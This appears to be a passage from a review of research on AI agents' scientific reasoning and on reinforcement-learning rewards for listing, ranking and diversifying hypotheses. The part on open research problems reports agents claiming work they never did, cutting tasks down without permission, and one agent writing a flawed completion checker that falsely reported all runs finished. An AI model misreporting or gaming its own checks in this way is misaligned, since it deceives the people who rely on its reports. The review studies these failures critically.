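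A bigger worry is that most of the breakdowns are missing links. The labelling model had instructions to omit any link it was unsure about. It also read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could have missed a measurement that the agent used much later. Experts who check the links the model recorded may not notice a missing one.

The paper also gives inconsistent rates for refutation-driven revision. The opening of its appendix on reasoning reports 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed results report 41% and 21%. The detailed results are probably correct, since they fit the overall rate of 26%.

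### How much depends on the model

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that these habits belong to the base model and that better scaffolds won't cure them. Part of their case is a statistical analysis of what predicts success. They first gave the models separate questions on the knowledge and the reasoning each domain requires, and estimated abilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It sets the probability of a correct answer at

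P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

A second model predicted success on the full tasks from these abilities, the domain and its difficulty level, the scaffold, and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, domain and difficulty level for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. The scaffold's share stayed small in all eight versions of the analysis.

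However, a share of variance depends on what the researchers chose to vary. Their models ranged from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, while both scaffolds were simple and differed mainly in how the model expressed its actions. They left out more elaborate designs, such as planners and groups of agents that debate, and acknowledged that their scores measure only what minimal scaffolds achieve.

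The analysis also averages each scaffold's effect across all three models, which hides some very large differences. GPT-OSS-120B built no catalytic surfaces correctly in ReAct and all of them with structured tool calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with ReAct on the easier spectra, at 42% against 25%. Much of GPT-OSS-120B's trouble may have been formatting, since 41% of its traces contained malformed responses. These malformed responses also make it doubtful that its ReAct traces show how it handles evidence.

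### Starting an agent partway through

The other evidence comes from an experiment in which agents took over from earlier runs. The researchers chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and saved traces of successful and failed runs. They replayed either the first one or two steps of a trace or all but the last one or two, repeating each tool call so that the agent continued from a real intermediate state. Each condition had 15 trials.

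When agents were training property predictors, seeing just one or two steps from a successful run raised their success rate above its usual level. On spectra, ions and synthesis planning, early steps made no difference, and success rose only when agents received almost the whole successful trace. When agents received nearly complete failed traces, success fell to 12% or less on spectra and ions but stayed at 40% or more on property prediction.

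The researchers conclude that mistaken reasoning anchors the agent. That may be so, but the ion task also limits how much of the sample an agent can use, and a failed run may have wasted most of it before the new agent took over. The first steps of a spectroscopy task are likely to be requests for data that any run would make, which would explain why replaying them didn't help.

According to the abstract, the reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful traces. The experiment doesn't show this, because it measured success and not the patterns in the new traces. Success went up, as expected when an agent is given most of the solution.

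### Does reasoning have to become a training target?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process behind an agent's results can't justify them until reasoning itself becomes a training target. They suggest their environments could provide the training signal. Part of this is hard to dispute, because a score for the final answer can reward a guess, as it did in the failed-job case.

But the study didn't train any models, so it offers no evidence that rewarding better reasoning would work. Its results are equally consistent with ordinary progress in models improving the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, revised a hypothesis in response to evidence about twice as often as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The comparison can't show whether process rewards, outcome rewards or something else produced the difference. All three models are now at least a year old.

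The claim that scaffolds can't fix the problem is easier to test, because other researchers have since built scaffolds that force an agent to track its beliefs.

### Writing beliefs down

Takahara and Mizoguchi designed one such scaffold, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. It gives the agent a registry that stores a probability and a permanent history for every hypothesis. The agent states a prior when it proposes a hypothesis. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and a computational result counts only if the agent certifies that the method was sound. The agent can declare a hypothesis supported at a probability of 0.8 or more and refuted at 0.2 or less, and it can shelve anything in between if it gives a reason. It can also refine a hypothesis or merge several into one, but only after the hypotheses involved have evidence attached or have reached a verdict.

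They tried the protocol on three questions about crystals. In each, the agent had to find out which crystal structure a fixed machine-learned model of atomic forces favours for each compound in a family, and explain the pattern. Some of the histories show the agent changing its mind. Its confidence that differences in size and bonding between two metals could produce an ordered crystal, even without a difference in charge, rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests. Its confidence in a plausible textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in a refined version of that explanation fell from 0.58 to 0.18.

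On one of the questions, the researchers compared this agent with a planning agent that had the same computational tools and the same model, GPT-5.5. They used step labels similar to those of Ríos-García and colleagues, so the comparison is also a small check on a newer model. The planning agent devoted 83% of its labelled steps to tests and none to updating beliefs. With the protocol, 78% of transitions from an evidence step led to a belief update.

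The comparison included only three runs of each agent, and it partly measures the tool itself. An agent with the protocol gets credit for an update whenever it attaches evidence that changes a probability. The planning agent had no such tool and would have had to write its updates in prose. The result suggests that GPT-5.5 rarely records belief changes unprompted, but it may still have acted on its evidence. The comparison also did not test whether the protocol led to better explanations.

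Across the three questions, every hypothesis with a prior above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say the agent may have reserved high priors for hypotheses that deserved them, or it may not have tested its high-prior hypotheses severely enough.

The charitable reading has some support, since merged hypotheses had an average prior of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones, and the agent had built them from ideas that already had evidence behind them. But if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated, about one in five hypotheses rated at 0.8 is false. With ten independent hypotheses at 0.8, the chance that all of them are true is only about 11%. The agent also chose the tests, certified the results and set the new probabilities, so nobody else could challenge a hypothesis it favoured. An experimenter could plant a false hypothesis in the registry with a prior of 0.85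 and see whether the agent ever refutes it.

The protocol's results depended on the model. On the same question, GPT-5.5 proposed an average of 14.7 hypotheses and resolved all of them. GPT-5.4-mini proposed 6.7 and left 36% unresolved, and GPT-4.1 proposed only four. In one run, GPT-4.1 ran computations but never attached the results to any hypothesis. This fits the view that a scaffold can't replace a capable model, although it can clearly change what one does.

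### Rival models that make predictions

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, provide stronger evidence that a scaffold can matter, because they measured success. Their agent writes each hypothesis as a structural causal model: a graph of which variables affect which others, with an equation for each effect. A computer can run such a hypothesis to see what it predicts. The agent keeps several rivals at once and works in rounds:

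1. It fits each rival to the evidence so far and looks for the experiment on which their predictions differ most.
2. It records every prediction before running the experiment.
3. It compares the predictions with the result and describes in words what each rival got wrong.
4. It revises the equations or the graph, and discards any revision that no longer fits the earlier evidence.

Suppose two competing hypotheses describe how a force weakens with distance. In one, the force is inversely proportional to distance, and in the other, to the square of distance. They may agree at the one distance the agent has measured. At twice that distance, the first predicts half the force and the second a quarter, so a measurement there will distinguish them.

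The main test used 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. With GPT-5.5, the ordinary agent succeeded on 7.3% of single attempts, while EvoSCM succeeded on 56.4% and needed fewer experiments. With the older GPT-5.4, EvoSCM succeeded on 38.1%. In this test, adding the EvoSCM scaffold, which required no training, made far more difference than changing the model. EvoSCM also did better on simulated materials and gene-network tasks.

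Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, scoring how well the agent explained each world's laws.

| Version, with GPT-5.5 | Explanation score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full EvoSCM, six rivals | 75.1 |
| Four rivals | 74.9 |
| One hypothesis | 63.3 |
| Ordinary agent | 51.6 |
| Hypotheses written as free text | 48.2 |
| Experiments chosen at random | 47.5 |

Keeping several rival hypotheses improved performance by about 12 points, but only when the hypotheses were executable. When they were written in free text, the agent did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Feedback that only encourages agents to list more alternatives in prose may therefore not help.

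Much of the loss from running random experiments may come from their being uninformative in general, rather than from their failure to test points on which rival hypotheses disagree. An agent with a single hypothesis has no rivals to compare, and it still scored 63.3%.

All these worlds are simulations with hidden laws that equations can describe exactly, which suits the method. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it where measurements are noisy, experiments are expensive and nobody knows the right answer. They also measured performance but didn't label traces for ignored evidence. Still, their fourth step directly targets the fault in the isopropyl case, because the agent has to reject a revision that contradicts what it has already seen.

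### Recent agents on open research problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested newer models on harder work. They gave nine agents 15 scientific papers, each with an unpublished follow-up direction from one of its authors, and asked for a complete follow-up paper with code and logs. The scientists set the conditions a successful paper had to meet. None of the 135 submissions met them all, and 114 failed the integrity check, for instance by claiming work the agent had never done.

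To find out why, the researchers read the traces of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement and wrote it up as a limitation, or settled for a weaker solution, when it should have fixed it. In 21, it cut down the task without permission.

Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker based on the same faulty schedule. The checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. This resembles the confirmation bias Heuer worried about, because the checker could only confirm the agent's schedule and could not detect the tests missing from it.

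These categories describe how a whole project was conducted, so the percentages aren't comparable with those of Ríos-García and colleagues. No submission fully succeeded, so the researchers couldn't check whether better work shows fewer of these behaviours. It is also unclear which models the review covers, because the paper describes the 64 submissions as spanning all nine agents but also as coming from a pool of 105, the number seven agents would produce.

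The integrity results suggest that newer models are improving. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its own score deserves some caution.

Sometimes it's unclear whether an agent should have kept going. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method missed the data-efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on three further materials. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent reported these failures and wrote the paper. Lee and colleagues count this as insufficient backtracking, because the task was to reach the target. But if the target was unreachable, admitting failure was the right response to the evidence, and a reward for persistence alone would have pushed the agent to keep defending its method.

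## Rewarding coverage and diversity in the set of candidates

In EvoSCM, the program around the model makes it keep several rival hypotheses. Developers can also try to train a model to propose several by itself, but the most common reward, 1 for the right answer and 0 for any other, discourages this.

### Why training on one answer narrows the output

Before the agent has read any logs from the failed job, the lock has a 0.6 probability of being the cause, the credential 0.3 and the deployment 0.1. An agent that varies its answer in those proportions is right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time. An agent that always blames the lock is right 60% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the agent towards always blaming the lock, although the cause is still just as uncertain.

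Asking the trained agent repeatedly does little to bring the alternatives back. Suppose it blames the lock in 98% of attempts and the credential in 1.5%. The chance that ten attempts mention the credential at least once is 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or 14%. For the agent that varied its answers, the chance was 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

Training can narrow a model's output even when several answers are equally correct. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a simplified model. One training step changes the logarithm of an answer's probability by α × π × A, where α is the learning rate, π is the answer's current probability and A is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose two correct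 answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Each has an advantage of 0.2, but the first answer's log-probability rises three times as much, so the gap between them widens even though they receive the same reward.

Researchers usually measure coverage with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each succeeds with probability p. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model for 20 passes through its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

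They argue that most of the training went into problems the model could already solve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight is almost certain to solve it within 256 attempts, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of answers. The argument is slightly overstated, because one success in eight attempts may be luck. If the true success rate is 1%, pass@256 is 92% and can still improve.

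Researchers disagree about whether this training also teaches a model to solve new problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points on pass@1 while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, and concludes that training taught the model to solve essentially no new problems. Yuan and colleagues found that early in training, their model began to solve problems it had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the original model. Whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve therefore depends on which problems the model trains on.

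### A reward for the whole list

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, change what the grader scores. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, asks the model to reason about several possibilities and then list K candidates in one response. The reward is the number of listed candidates that appear in the set of correct answers:

R = Σ 1[aᵢ ∈ Y*], for i = 1 to K,

where aᵢ is the i-th candidate, Y* is the set of correct answers, and the bracket counts 1 if the candidate is in that set and 0 if it isn't. A format rule requires the candidates to be distinct. If two match after the program has tidied up their spelling, the whole response earns nothing.

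When there is one correct answer, this reward is the ordinary 1 or 0 for a single candidate. If there are several candidates, at most one can be right, so the reward is 1 if the correct answer is anywhere on the list. Puri and colleagues call this a pass@K objective, but a list of distinct candidates is more likely to include the correct answer than K independent attempts. In the failed-job case, a list of the lock and the credential contains the true cause 90% of the time. Two independent guesses drawn with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 include it only 68% of the time, because they often repeat each other.

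When a question has several correct answers, the reward rises with each one the model lists. To earn the full reward, the model must list them all or, if the list is too short, fill it with any of the correct answers.

The formula ignores order, so a correct candidate in third place gets the same reward as one in first. It also doesn't penalize wrong candidates, though the list's fixed length limits padding. *PRISM* (2026), which trains a model to recover another model's instructions from its internal activations, uses a stricter reward that penalizes unsupported items and lists more than one and a half times as long as the true one.

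Apart from the format rule, nothing in the formula rewards variety. Suppose hypotheses A and B are always right or wrong together and are right in half of all cases, while C is right in another 40%. In a list of two, A and B earn an average reward of 1.0, while A and C earn 0.9. But the list with A and C contains a correct hypothesis 90% of the time, compared with 50% for A and B. A developer who wants at least one correct hypothesis on the list should reward that directly.

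### What the experiments found

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on three kinds of task with K = 3. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and history, and the answer key lists every condition plausible on that record. HotPotQA consists of trivia questions with one right answer each, and the researchers removed some of the paragraphs needed to find it. In MBPP, the model writes short programs, which the researchers check by running tests.

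They compared the new method with a model trained to give one answer, which they sampled three times. They also asked that model, without further training, to list three answers.

| Task | Measure | One-answer training, three samples | One-answer training, asked for a list | Multi-Answer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | Average number correct | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| DDXPlus | Top-1 accuracy | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
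| HotPotQA | Average number correct | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| HotPotQA | Top-1 accuracy | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| MBPP | Average number correct | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| MBPP | Top-1 accuracy | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The set reward may not have caused the lower top-1 accuracy on DDXPlus. Just asking the model for a list had already lowered accuracy to 0.42 (middle column), and training on the set reward then helped the model find more correct diagnoses without lowering top-1 accuracy further.

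The large gain in coding is harder to interpret. When asked for three programs, the original model, with no extra training, scored 0.34 on its first, while the model trained to write one program scored 0.29. The one-answer training seems to have gone badly on this task, so it makes a weak baseline.

The paper's units are inconsistent. It calls the average number correct "coverage" but defines coverage as the number correct divided by K, which can't exceed 1, so the coding figure of 1.35 must be a plain count. The DDXPlus figure of 0.79 must also be a count, because the first diagnosis was correct only 42% of the time, and for 79% of the listed diagnoses to be correct, the second and third would have to be correct almost always. Elsewhere the paper gives a DDXPlus coverage of 0.68 for lists of three and 0.62 for lists of five, and also says that longer lists contain more correct diagnoses.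 That is possible only if these figures are shares, and 68% of three is about two correct diagnoses per list, far more than 0.79. The comparisons within the table are probably sound, but the absolute numbers need care.

The researchers also drew 30 diagnoses per patient from each model, taking 30 single answers from one and ten lists of three from the other. The single answers contained about four different diagnoses on average, and the lists about eight. Lists also took fewer tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), because the model reasons once for all three candidates. On DDXPlus, a list took 677 tokens, and three separate answers took 1,191.

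### When a longer list is worth a worse first answer

One of the DDXPlus patients is a 61-year-old man with fever and chest pain who is coughing up blood. The answer key has nine conditions, including pneumonia and tuberculosis. The model trained for one answer gave tuberculosis, which is on the key. The Multi-Answer model listed pulmonary embolism first, which isn't on the key, followed by pneumonia and tuberculosis, which are.

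A clinic that treats whatever diagnosis comes first would be better off with the single answer, while a doctor who plans to investigate all three would prefer the list. On average, Multi-Answer RL produces 0.08 fewer correct first answers per patient but 0.25 more correct answers in second or third place (0.79 − 0.42 = 0.37, up from 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12). By this rough estimate, the list is better if a correct diagnosis in second or third place is worth at least a third as much as one in first.

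The estimate leaves out the burden of ruling out wrong diagnoses. Three samples from the one-answer model contain fewer than two different diagnoses on average, while the list always has three, so a doctor would have about one more wrong diagnosis per patient to rule out. The list may still be worthwhile if that takes a blood test, but probably not if it takes a biopsy.

An agent that has to act on its own needs a good first answer. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out that in many systems repeated attempts are impractical or can't be checked reliably, and they explain how training for pass@k can make first answers worse. For any one problem, training for pass@k updates the model in the same direction as training for pass@1, but multiplies the size of the update by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem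 in one attempt. With k = 4, the multiplier is 2.9 for a problem the model solves 10% of the time and 0.004 for one it solves 90% of the time. All problems share the same model, so if learning the hard ones interferes with the easy ones, the updates from the easy ones are too small to correct much of the damage.

### Rewarding the candidates and the final choice separately

PARAGATOR, from Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, gives generation and selection different rewards. One model does both jobs:

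1. It attempts a problem several times independently.
2. It receives a reward for these attempts based on whether any of them is right.
3. It reads the problem again together with all the attempts and writes a final answer.
4. It receives a second reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

The first reward scores attempts in groups. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. Ordinary training would compare each attempt with the average score of 0.25, giving the right ones an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. PARAGATOR instead scores groups of, say, four attempts, giving a group 1 if any member is right. Of the 70 possible groups, 55 contain a right attempt, so the average is 0.786. Every group that includes a particular right attempt scores 1, so that attempt's advantage is 0.214. Groups that include a particular wrong attempt score 0.714 on average, so its advantage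 is −0.071.

Once five of the eight attempts are right, every group of four contains a right one, so all the advantages are zero and the problem no longer affects training. That would avoid much of the overtraining Yuan and colleagues describe. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the attempts differ, so a wrong attempt that tries a new idea gets the same −0.071 advantage as one that repeats an old mistake.

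Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on competition maths and compared several methods. The scores below are percentages averaged over four benchmarks. For the last column, the model combined its attempts three times, using each round's answers as the candidates for the next.

| Training | One attempt | Any of four attempts | After three rounds of combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
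| Single attempts only | 24.9 | 33.6 | 28.1 |
| Combining only, on stored attempts | 19.7 | 27.4 | 31.5 |
| Both, with each attempt rewarded separately | 24.9 | 33.2 | 27.5 |
| PARAGATOR | 26.2 | 37.2 | 34.0 |

PARAGATOR's four benchmark scores for any of four attempts average 37.24, not the 33.19 printed in the paper. The printed figure is the average of the row above and seems to have been repeated by mistake. It would mean that PARAGATOR's candidates are no better than those from ordinary training.

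In this experiment, rewarding the set didn't make single attempts worse. The advantage was smaller for a model that had already been trained extensively. On PrincipiaBench, a set of science and maths problems, PARAGATOR scored 58.1 after combining attempts, slightly below the 58.7 of the version that rewards each attempt separately. It scored higher on competition maths, 61.4 to 58.9.

Aggarwal and colleagues say that combining can't do better than the best of the original attempts because the model can't build a right answer out of wrong ones, which is van Fraassen's bad lot problem again. Their tests of models without this training support the claim, but the table only partly supports it. The model trained only to combine finished at 31.5%, although its first four attempts contained a right answer 27.4% of the time. It may have solved some problems from scratch while reading the candidates.

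All of these problems have answers that a program or another model can check against a reference, unlike a server failure that nobody has explained yet.

### What counts as a different hypothesis

A list of three is less useful if two of its entries are the same hypothesis in different words. "The credential expired" and "the login token was past its end date" would lead an engineer to the same log and repair, and the duplicate takes a place that could have gone to the deployment hypothesis. The two are also right or wrong together, like A and B in the earlier example, so a reward that counts correct candidates will favour the pair whenever the grader accepts both wordings.

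The simplest way to check whether two candidates differ is to compare their text, as Puri and colleagues do for diagnoses. Their comparison of answers to one medical question lists "pleuritis" and "pleurisy" separately, though both are names for the same condition. Treating synonyms as separate answers inflates the count of different diagnoses, but is unlikely to inflate the count of correct ones, because a candidate has to match the answer key exactly.

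For programs, they compare syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code and ignore its layout. One MBPP task is to decide whether two numbers have the same number of digits. The Multi-Answer model wrote three programs with different trees, but a reader would see only two methods. The first and third programs both turn the numbers into text and compare the lengths, differing only in where they store the intermediate results. The second repeatedly divides each number by ten until it reaches zero and counts the steps.

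Running the programs gives the same grouping and also reveals a mistake. For 0 and 5, the first and third programs correctly output that the two have the same number of digits. The second outputs that they don't, because it counts no digits in 0. GEAR also compares hypotheses by their predictions.

An earlier system also scored hypotheses by what they predict. In 2024, Jiaxin Bai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to generate hypotheses over knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about how things are related. The model was given a set of items and trained to write a logical description that explained why they belonged together. The reward depended on how closely the items that fitted the description matched the observed ones. For example, if the observed items were Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest, "capitals on the Danube" would also return Belgrade, so three of the four cities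 would match. Any other description that returned the same four cities would get the same reward. But the system scored each hypothesis separately, so the reward did not encourage the model to produce alternatives.

Most hypotheses written in ordinary language can't be run this way. Orney and colleagues instead have a language model sort answers into clusters by the strategy they use. The reward for a set is its average correctness multiplied by its diversity, which is the number of different strategies divided by the number of answers. Four answers that include two right ones and use three strategies score 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, while four right answers that all use one strategy score 1 × 0.25 = 0.25.

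Training on the set score preserved variety well on maths problems, and the model kept improving as the number of attempts grew. With ordinary GRPO, the trained model fell behind the untrained one once each had 32 attempts, and a separate bonus for unusual strategies didn't prevent this. For diagnosis, though, a reward that can rank a set with two right answers above one with four is hard to defend, especially since AbductionBench found more diverse hypotheses in the traces that ended in wrong answers. Two strategies can also lead to the same hypothesis, so the clusters would have to group hypotheses rather than strategies.

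Whether a method appears to work can depend on how diversity is measured. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) scores the same models on three measures of diversity, and ordinary GRPO lowers all three. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, another method, Unlikely, triples one score relative to the original model and nearly halves another, so a developer could report either a gain or a loss in diversity.

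Comparing hypotheses by their predictions comes closest to what an investigator needs, because testing can't distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same result for every test. The predictions should cover the effects of a repair as well as what is already in the logs. An expired credential and a revoked one may produce the same refused login, but renewing the credential might fix only the first problem, so both hypotheses belong on the list.

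## Rewarding the order of candidates and their stated probabilities

An engineer who takes over the failed job will probably check the causes in the order the agent lists them. Multi-Answer RL's set reward doesn't depend on that order, but developers can use one that does. They can also ask the agent for the probability of each cause, reward it for stating the probabilities honestly, and rank the causes by probability.

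### Two formulas for order

The simpler formula is the reciprocal rank. The reward is 1/r if the true cause is in place r on the list, and 0 if the list omits it. With the failed-job probabilities (0.6 for the lock, 0.3 for the credential and 0.1 for the deployment), listing the lock and then the credential gives an average reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.75, while the reverse order gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.60. The agent therefore maximizes its average reward by listing causes from most to least probable.

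Adding a cause with probability p to the end of the list, at rank r, raises the expected reward by p/r without changing what the causes above it contribute. An agent maximizing expected reward should therefore keep listing causes for as long as it can think of any.

Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, use a formula that makes length costly. They train a model to diagnose diseases from a patient's history and a description of tissue under the microscope. If the true diagnosis is in place i on a list of n, the reward is

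R = e^(−i/t) / (e^(−1/t) + e^(−2/t) + … + e^(−n/t)).

The developer sets the temperature, t. With two candidates and t = 1.5, first place is worth 0.66 and second place 0.34, so listing the lock first and the credential second gives an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.50. The table gives the expected reward for each sensible list in the failed-job case.

| List | Reciprocal rank | Position-weighted, t = 0.8 | Position-weighted, t = 1.5 |
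|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Lock, credential | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Lock, credential, deployment | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The position-weighted reward falls because the weights on any list add up to 1. The expected reward is therefore a weighted average of the listed causes' probabilities, which can't exceed the highest of them. A single guess at the most likely cause has an expected reward at least as high as that of any longer list, and the two tie only when the listed causes are equally likely.

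The temperature determines how much a longer list reduces the reward. On a list of ten, a true diagnosis in first place receives 0.71 at t = 0.8 but only 0.49 at t = 1.5. At very low temperatures, nearly all the weight is on first place, so extra candidates reduce the reward by almost nothing. At very high temperatures, every place is worth about 1/n, so the reward depends heavily on the list's length and hardly at all on its order. Hua and colleagues use 0.8 for the first list, when the model has little information, and 1.5 after test results arrive.

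### Whether a second candidate pays

The model also proposes tests with its first list, and it earns a bonus of 0.1 if a judge model decides that those tests can tell the diagnoses apart. In the failed-job case, adding the credential at t = 0.8 lowers the reward by about 0.07, which is less than the bonus. With the bonus, listing two causes earns 0.63 and listing three earns 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the lock alone. If the lock had a probability of 0.9 and the credential 0.07, adding the credential would lower the reward by about 0.18, which is more than the bonus. This incentive seems sensible because the agent would list alternatives when it is unsure and leave them out when it is nearly certain.

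But it works only if a list with one diagnosis can't earn the bonus, and the published instructions are unclear about this. The judge has to check whether the tests can "effectively differentiate among the given diagnoses", but there is no rule for a single diagnosis. A judge might refuse the bonus because there is nothing to differentiate, or grant it because the test would confirm the diagnosis. If the judge grants it, the lock alone earns 0.70 and a single guess is best again. One more sentence in the instructions would remove the ambiguity.

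### The pathology experiment

Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on 959 cases. The model first lists up to ten diagnoses and requests tests, then reads the results and gives a final diagnosis. They tested it on 386 other cases, and three language models judged whether each diagnosis matched the true one.

The true diagnosis was on the first list in 64.8% of cases, about the same as for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model (63.6%). The final diagnosis was right in 38.2% of cases, well below QwQ-32B's 48.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate worked examples, with no reward, reached 49.6% and 30.1%, so the reinforcement learning seems to have helped. The comparison with larger models is less clear because the paper doesn't report how long their lists were, and a longer list is more likely to include the true diagnosis.

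The researchers also trained versions with different rewards. The reward labeled "Any place" in the table is 1 if the true diagnosis is anywhere on the list.

| Reward | Truth on first list (%) | Final diagnosis right (%) | Average length of first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place | 62.4 | 31.4 | 9.56 |
| t = 0.8 in both stages | 65.2 | 32.5 | 8.66 |
| t = 1.5 in both stages | 57.2 | 31.6 | 7.25 |
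| t = 0.8, then t = 1.5 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 7.39 |

The any-place reward produced the longest lists, as expected, but not the best coverage. The paper mistakenly describes it as the position-weighted reward at a temperature near zero. At that temperature, the formula gives credit only for first place.

None of the lists shrank to one diagnosis, although the formula gives a single diagnosis a higher score when the bonus is unavailable or a single diagnosis can also earn it. The instructions ask for several diagnoses, and if the model never gives just one, training cannot reinforce that answer. A long list also lowers the score only slightly when many diseases are about equally likely, as they may be before any tests.

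Changing the temperature between stages gave the best final accuracy, by nearly six percentage points. With 386 cases, the margin of error on 38% is about five points either way. The published 95% interval of 35.3% to 39.7% looks too narrow, perhaps because it treats three judges' verdicts on the same case as independent. The gain may be real, but the experiment needs to be repeated to confirm it.

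Although the reward is based on order, the paper doesn't report how often the true diagnosis came first on the initial list, only how often it came first after the test results. A simulator produces those results. It is another language model whose instructions include the true diagnosis, and it can reveal too much. In one published case, a 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid. The trained model listed ten diagnoses, eight of them beginning with "metastatic", and all ten were wrong. It then asked for molecular testing without saying what to test for. The simulator returned a positive result for HHV-8, the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma, and the model gave Kaposi sarcoma as its final answer. That correct answer came more from the simulator than from the model's list, and similar hints may have affected the other models' final scores.

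### Reciprocal rank in practice

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, tested the reciprocal-rank reward on medical exam questions, which they rewrote so that the model had to supply its own answers. They also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one version, a program checked whether a candidate contained the reference answer's wording. In another, a judge model decided whether the two meant the same thing. All the scores below come from a judge model. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1/r over all questions, as a percentage.

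| Training reward | Truth on list (%) | Mean reciprocal rank (%) | Average place of truth when listed | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.0 | 33.1 | 1.45 | 2.4 |
| Any place, matched by text | 56.6 | 40.3 | 2.07 | 5.9 |
| 1/r, matched by text | 61.6 | 44.9 | 2.11 | 17.0 |
| 1/r, matched by a judge | 60.9 | 48.7 | 1.64 | 4.5 |

With text matching, the reciprocal-rank reward raised the mean reciprocal rank by 12 points because the model included the right answer in its list more often. The reward apparently didn't teach the model to order its candidates. When the right answer was on the list, it was further down on average than before training. This doesn't prove that the ordering got worse, since the answers the model newly found were probably for harder questions. But the any-place reward, which ignores order, left the right answer in almost the same average place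 as the reciprocal-rank reward did (2.07 against 2.11).

The average of 17 candidates fits the prediction that the reciprocal-rank reward does nothing to limit length. Yet the any-place reward should encourage long lists even more, because a tenth-place candidate with a 1% chance of being right adds 0.01 to the expected any-place reward and only 0.001 to the expected reciprocal rank. The formula allows long lists, but something else must determine how long they get. With four other starting models, lists under the text-matched rewards averaged more than 700 items. Taveekitworachai and colleagues suspect that these models began repeating themselves and became less likely to stop.

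The matching method may also matter. If a program checks for exact wording, the model has a reason to list several names for one disease, since only one may match the answer key. A judge that accepts synonyms removes that reason, which could explain why the model's lists averaged only 4.5 items with such a judge.

A developer could also subtract a fixed penalty for each candidate listed. With a penalty of 0.05, the credential would still be worth listing second because it adds 0.15, but the deployment would not be worth listing because it adds only 0.033. The penalty could reflect the effort needed to investigate a cause.

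Both formulas assume one true answer, but answer keys sometimes omit other acceptable answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rechecked lists for 1,149 exam questions against a version of the key in which experts had marked every valid answer. Of the lists that had counted as wrong, 43 contained a valid answer, and a reciprocal-rank reward based on the original key would have given each of those 43 lists 0.

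*SkinFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the ranking of diagnoses, in a model that reads photographs of skin conditions. On one benchmark, the model beat a much larger general model by 12 points on its first diagnosis and by 29 points on its first six. *SkinFlow* changed the model's image processing as well, so the reward may not be responsible for these gains.

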